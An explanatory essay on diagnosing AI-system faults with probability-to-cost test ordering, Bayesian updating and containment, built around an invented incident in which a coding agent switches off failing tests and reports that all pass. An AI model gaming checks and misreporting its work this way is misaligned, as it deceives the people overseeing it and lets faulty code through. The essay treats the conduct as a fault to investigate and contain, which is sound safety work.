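An invented incident shows how to choose between them. On a Monday, staff at a software company notice that their coding agent has been switching off failing tests and then reporting that all tests pass. It did this in 24% of sessions over the weekend, compared with 1% a month earlier. They suspect three main causes. First, engineers changed the settings of the software that runs the agent the previous Friday. Second, the agent keeps a notes file for each project and reads it at the start of every session, which makes a feedback loop possible. Third, the company adopted a new version of the model two weeks ago, and this version may have learned in training to get past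 checks by any means that works.

### What to expect from each test

The table shows what should happen to an unwanted behaviour after each change if only one cause is present.

| Test | Faulty chip | Serving fault | Loop through saved text | Habit | Misread instruction | Learned strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun on other hardware | Stops | Continues, unless the fault affects only one kind of chip | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
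| Roll back the serving software | Continues | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Run older weights | Continues | Usually continues | May continue | Weakens or stops | May change | Weakens or stops |
| Clarify the instruction | Continues | Continues | May weaken | May weaken | Stops | May weaken |
| Change the incentive | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues | Little change | Rises or falls with the incentive |
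| Cut the loop | Continues | Continues | Weakens or stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |

The first column covers a chip that makes errors while the model is running. If a chip corrupted the weights during training, the results will look more like those for a habit. Cutting a loop that runs through training data has no effect until the company trains another model.

A test is useful only if its result differs between the causes under consideration. Changing the incentive can separate a habit from a strategy, but rerunning the agent on other hardware can't, because the behaviour continues in both cases. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter from its guide for engineers who keep online services running, recommends tests with mutually exclusive outcomes, so that a result supports one group of explanations and rules out another. A rollback comes close to this. A clearer instruction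 is less decisive, since it may weaken the behaviour under three causes and stop it under a fourth.

Investigators also need to check that a test changes only one thing. When ByteDance's engineers install new training code, they normally restart the job, possibly on different machines. If a fault then appears, either the code or a machine could be the cause. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* describes a way to replace the code while keeping the job on the same machines, which removes this ambiguity.

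### How far should a result change the odds?

Suppose the investigators give a serving fault a probability of 0.5, a loop 0.3 and a learned strategy 0.2, and assume for now that only one is present. They consider running the previous model with Friday's settings and the same notes. If that model hardly ever switches tests off, they can update the probabilities with Bayes' rule. They multiply each starting probability by the chance of this result if that cause were present, then divide by the sum of the three products, which here is 0.36.

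| Cause | Starting probability | Chance of this result | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving fault | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 14% |
| Loop | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 42% |
| Learned strategy | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 44% |

The serving fault becomes the least likely cause, because it would probably have affected the previous model too. If the result had been equally likely under all three causes, their probabilities wouldn't have changed.

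The starting probabilities can come from records of past incidents. ByteDance's engineers counted the causes of three symptoms in a month of large training jobs. Infrastructure caused 21 of the 26 hangs, while the engineers' own code caused 41 of the 62 illegal memory accesses. The team should therefore check infrastructure first when a job hangs, and its own code first after an illegal memory access. Google recommends looking at recent changes early, because a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it. Friday's change of settings is therefore a good reason to give the serving fault the highest probability.

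If all tests cost the same, the best one is the one expected to leave the least uncertainty. De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, describe a program that used this principle to find faults in electronic circuits. It measured uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum covers every possible explanation. Entropy is zero when one explanation is certain and highest when all are equally likely. If a chain of four equally reliable components gives a wrong output, the best place to measure is the middle. If the first component is 2.5 times as likely to fail as each of the others, it is better to measure just after that one.

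### Probability divided by cost

Tests rarely cost the same. *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1994) describes a method for finding the sequence of repairs and observations that gets a device working at the lowest expected cost. The method includes a simple rule, which is to start with the cause that has the highest ratio of probability to cost. Heckerman and colleagues applied the method to printers, photocopier feeders, cars and gas turbines.

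To see why, compare two causes with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and testing costs c₁ and c₂. Testing the first cause first costs c₁, plus c₂ if the first test fails to find the fault. It is the cheaper order when

c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂ < c₂ + (1 − p₂)c₁,

which simplifies to

p₁ / c₁ > p₂ / c₂.

The same argument applies to any two neighbouring tests in a longer list, so sorting the whole list by this ratio gives the lowest expected cost. The rule assumes that exactly one fault is present, that the cost of each test doesn't depend on the others, and that the investigators learn nothing between tests except whether they have found the fault.

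In the incident, the investigators estimate these times:

| Cause | Probability | Hours to test | Probability per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving fault | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Loop | 0.3 | 10 | 0.03 |
| Learned strategy | 0.2 | 40 | 0.005 |

They always spend the first hour on the serving software. Half the time they also need the loop test, and a fifth of the time they need all three:

1 + (0.5 × 10) + (0.2 × 40) = 14 hours on average.

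The reverse order takes

40 + (0.8 × 10) + (0.5 × 1) = 48.5 hours.

Both figures include the last test, although by then the investigators could identify the remaining cause by elimination. Running that test is still sensible in case the true cause isn't on their list.

Sometimes a less likely cause should be tested first because its test is quicker. If one cause has a probability of 0.2 and takes an hour to test, and another has a probability of 0.5 and takes ten hours, testing the less likely cause first saves an hour and a half on average.

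The same arithmetic shows whether a preliminary observation is worth making. Heckerman and colleagues count an observation as valuable only if it reduces the expected cost of the later steps by more than its own cost. By this standard, running the previous model first has no value, however informative it is. The serving test would still have the highest ratio and the strategy test the lowest whatever the result, so the investigators would take the same steps in the same order.

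Reading a sample of the agent's reasoning could change the order. Suppose the sample has a 90% chance of containing remarks about getting past the check if the agent has learned a strategy, and a 5% chance otherwise. Finding such remarks would raise the probability of a strategy from 20% to 82% and move its test ahead of the loop test. Averaged over both outcomes, the later tests would take 12.8 hours instead of 14, so reading the sample is worthwhile if it takes less than 1.2 hours.

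The cost of a test also includes undoing any changes it makes, which is easy to forget. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 1996) extends the method to tests that change a device's configuration, such as printing to a local printer to find out whether the network is at fault, and includes the cost of changing the configuration back. For an AI company, such a test could mean moving users to an older system for an hour and then returning them.

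### Where the rule fails

**Shared preparation.** Tests often need the same preparation. Suppose three possible causes each take ten hours to test. Causes A and B have a probability of 0.3 each, and cause C has 0.4, so the rule puts C first. But the tests for A and B both need the same copy of the production system, which takes nine hours to build, so whichever is tested second takes only one hour. Testing A, then B, then C takes 14.7 hours on average, compared with 16.3 hours if C comes first.

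**Unreliable tests.** The rule also assumes that a test always detects the cause it checks for, if that cause is present. If a test would catch an intermittent chip fault only 10% of the time, investigators should multiply the probability of that fault by 0.1 before dividing by the cost of the test.

If a system may have more than one fault, investigators have to consider combinations of causes. Five possible causes give 32 combinations (2⁵), including the one in which nothing is wrong, and each additional cause doubles the number.

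De Kleer and Williams show that just two faults can badly mislead an investigation. In their example, a circuit has three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders. Adder A1 adds the results of M1 and M2, and A2 adds those of M2 and M3. Each multiplier should give 6 and each adder 12. Every component has a 1% chance of being faulty. But M2 gives 4, and A2 gives 2 more than the sum of its inputs. A1's output is therefore 10, while the two errors cancel in A2, so its output is the correct 12.

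After the wrong output from A1, the most likely causes are faults in A1, M1 and M2, each with a probability of about 32%. The correct output from A2 then appears to rule out M2, because a fault in M2 alone would have made both sums wrong. A measurement of M1 gives the right value, which raises the probability of a fault in A1 to 94.2%, although A1 is working. Only a direct measurement of M2 reveals the mistake. After one more measurement, of M3, the correct pair of faults has a probability of 97%.

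A normal reading rules out a fault in a component only if no other fault could be cancelling its effect. Similarly, Anthropic's workaround for one bug hid a deeper one in the compiler.

Complaints that don't fit together can be an early sign of several faults. Claude Code's users reported very different problems in spring 2026 because, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the three changes responsible each affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule. Sorting complaints by date and product feature before testing anything could show that there is more than one fault.

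A test can change the symptom being investigated, so the best order is to read existing records first, then experiment on a copy of the system, and change the live system last. De Kleer and Williams assume that measuring a device doesn't affect it and that its components don't fail intermittently, but neither assumption is safe for AI systems. Google gives the example of an engineer who turns on detailed logging to investigate a slow service. If the service gets slower, the engineer can't tell whether the original problem has grown or the logging is slowing it down.

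Some tests lose their value once developers have used them, so these should come late even if they are easy to run. Developers should save at least one of them to check the repair.

### Contain the danger first

The probability-to-cost rule counts the investigators' time but leaves out the damage a system can do while they work. In the incident, the agent can add code to the company's products without human approval. Suppose there is a 2% chance that it is also switching off security checks, and that by the end of the investigation this would cause damage worth 5,000 hours of work. Requiring a person to approve every change would cost 20 hours and prevent the damage. The expected damage is

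0.02 × 5,000 = 100 hours,

so the company should require approval immediately, even though this explanation is very probably wrong. Containment would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.4%.

Google gives similar advice for major outages. Engineers should begin by making the service work as well as it can, for instance by sending traffic to healthy machines, even though their first instinct may be to look for the root cause. Google compares this with pilot training, which teaches that the first job in an emergency is to fly the plane. ByteDance also puts isolation ahead of diagnosis. If quick checks don't identify a faulty machine, its system removes the whole group of suspect machines. This takes some healthy machines out of service, but finding the faulty ones can be slow. In one case, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines responsible for silent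 data corruption.

Containment can destroy evidence, so investigators should first save the logs and a copy of the system if they can do so quickly. They should also prefer narrow, reversible measures, such as requiring approval for code changes, which leaves the agent's behaviour available for study.

### The incident from start to finish

On Monday the company requires human approval for every code change. The investigators save the model version, settings, notes files and transcripts, then sort the weekend's sessions by date and machine. The behaviour became much more common on Friday and appears on every machine, so a faulty chip is unlikely.

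They test the serving software first. On a copy of the system, they restore the old settings and have the agent repeat 400 recorded tasks. The rate at which it switches tests off falls from 24% to 8%. Someone who expected a single fault might stop here, since the rollback has removed two-thirds of the problem. But 8% is still far above the normal 1%, so the investigators go on to the notes files and test every combination, with 400 runs of each:

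| Settings | Notes kept | Notes emptied |
|---|---|---|
| Friday's | 24% | 9% |
| Old | 8% | 1% |

The difference between 8% and 1% is nearly five standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. The transcripts show that Friday's settings cut the time limit for each test from ten minutes to one. Slow tests timed out, and the agent switched them off and wrote in its notes that they were unreliable. Later sessions followed these notes even after the old time limit was restored.

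This doesn't explain why the agent switched the tests off instead of reporting the failures. With Friday's settings and the full notes, the previous model switches the tests off in only 3% of runs, so the new weights matter too. In the earlier calculation, a result like this lowered the probability of a serving fault to 14%. That calculation was correct for a single cause, but here there were two other causes besides a serving fault.

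The investigators next test why the new model switches off tests. A clear instruction to report failing tests lowers the rate from 24% to 15%. Telling the model that the company's check will count a switched-off test as a failure lowers it to 4%. An equally firm sentence about an unrelated check leaves it at 22%, so a stern warning alone doesn't explain the effect. The behaviour depends strongly on whether it helps the model pass the company's check, which is good evidence of a learned strategy. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model could also infer from the sentence about switched-off tests that the company disapproves of them.

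The incident therefore has a combined cause. The new settings created an obstacle, the new weights made the agent likely to get round it, and the notes passed the workaround on to later sessions. Restoring the settings lowers the rate by 16 percentage points, emptying the notes by 15, and going back to the previous model by 21. These reductions add up to 52 points, more than twice the 23-point rise, so the investigators can't divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%. As with a model's interacting motives, the effect of removing one factor depends on which others are present.

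The three sets of tests took all 51 hours, instead of the expected 14, because the investigators couldn't stop at the first cause they found. Engineers restore the time limit the same day and then clean the notes. Changing the reward and retraining the model takes longer, so people continue to approve code changes until the new version passes a test that wasn't used in the investigation.

### When to stop

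Heckerman and colleagues give a rule for when to stop testing. At any stage the troubleshooter can make a "service call", such as replacing the whole device, which is expensive but certain to solve the problem. A service call that costs C is the best choice when 1/C is higher than the probability-to-cost ratio of every remaining test.

For an AI company, the equivalent might be to withdraw a model and return to the previous one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the remaining problem is a learned strategy and a 50% chance that it is something nobody has thought of. Testing and correcting the strategy would take 40 hours, and going back to the previous model would take 60. The ratios are

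0.5 / 40 = 0.0125 and 1 / 60 ≈ 0.0167,

so the company should go back to the previous model. Trying the test first would take 40 + (0.5 × 60) = 70 hours on average.

This calculation covers only how quickly the company can restore its service. If the company withdraws a model without finding the cause, it may train the same fault into the next one. The company can use the rule to decide when to stop experiments that leave its users worse off, but investigators may still have good reason to keep studying a saved copy of the model.

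Investigators should stop looking for the cause when every remaining test is too dangerous, needs evidence that no longer exists, or couldn't change what anyone does. In the incident, it is still unclear whether the agent knew that its users would object. The answer matters because an agent that knowingly acts against its users' wishes needs closer supervision in other work too. Another test is worth running if the investigators can find one that separates the two possibilities. If they can't, they should report that they don't know whether the agent knew.

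Even in de Kleer and Williams's five-part circuit, the investigation ended with 97% confidence in the diagnosis and nothing left to measure. Google warns that engineers can often find only probable causes in a live system, because they can't always reproduce a failure safely. An honest report gives a separate level of confidence for each claim and includes the tests that found nothing. In this case, the company could say that the settings and the notes both contributed, that the new model has probably learned a strategy for getting past checks, and that nobody has established whether it knew the strategy was unwanted.
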